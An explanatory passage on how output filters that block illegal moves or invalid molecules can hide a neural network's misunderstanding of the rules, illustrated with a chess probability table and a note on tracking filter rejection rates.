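| Starting square | Probability | Most likely ending squares |
|---|---|---|
| f8 | 0.5 | h6 (0.9), c5 (0.06) |
| a7 | 0.3 | a6 (0.9) |

The move f8h6 is illegal because the pawn on g7 blocks the bishop. A filter that works on single tokens accepts f8, since the bishop has legal moves, then rejects h6 and outputs f8c5. The network gave f8c5 a probability of 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03, compared with 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for a7a6.

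A filter on whole moves would choose a7a6. But if the network tried f8h6 because it had lost track of the pawn on g7, it may also have chosen its legal moves for a position other than the one on the board. Blocking the illegal move hides this mistake, which the test reveals. Kolasani and colleagues let more than 50 language models ask for the list of legal moves, but only the most powerful reasoning models could consistently beat a player that moved at random.

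The mistakes that a filter hides matter most when it checks only some of the rules. A filter can remove every molecule with a five-bonded carbon but miss those that are unstable for reasons it does not test. The remaining molecules have all passed the filter, so people may trust them more than the model warrants. A developer who uses a filter should therefore record how often it removes an output. A high rate is a sign that the model may not have learned the rules being checked, although a low rate is little evidence that it has learned the others.

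Blocking also doesn't help a researcher who hopes to discover unknown rules, such as those of protein structure, because both a filter and the full test need a complete checker. The researcher can still use chess or street maps to compare training methods before choosing one for proteins, though the method that works best on chess may not work best on proteins.
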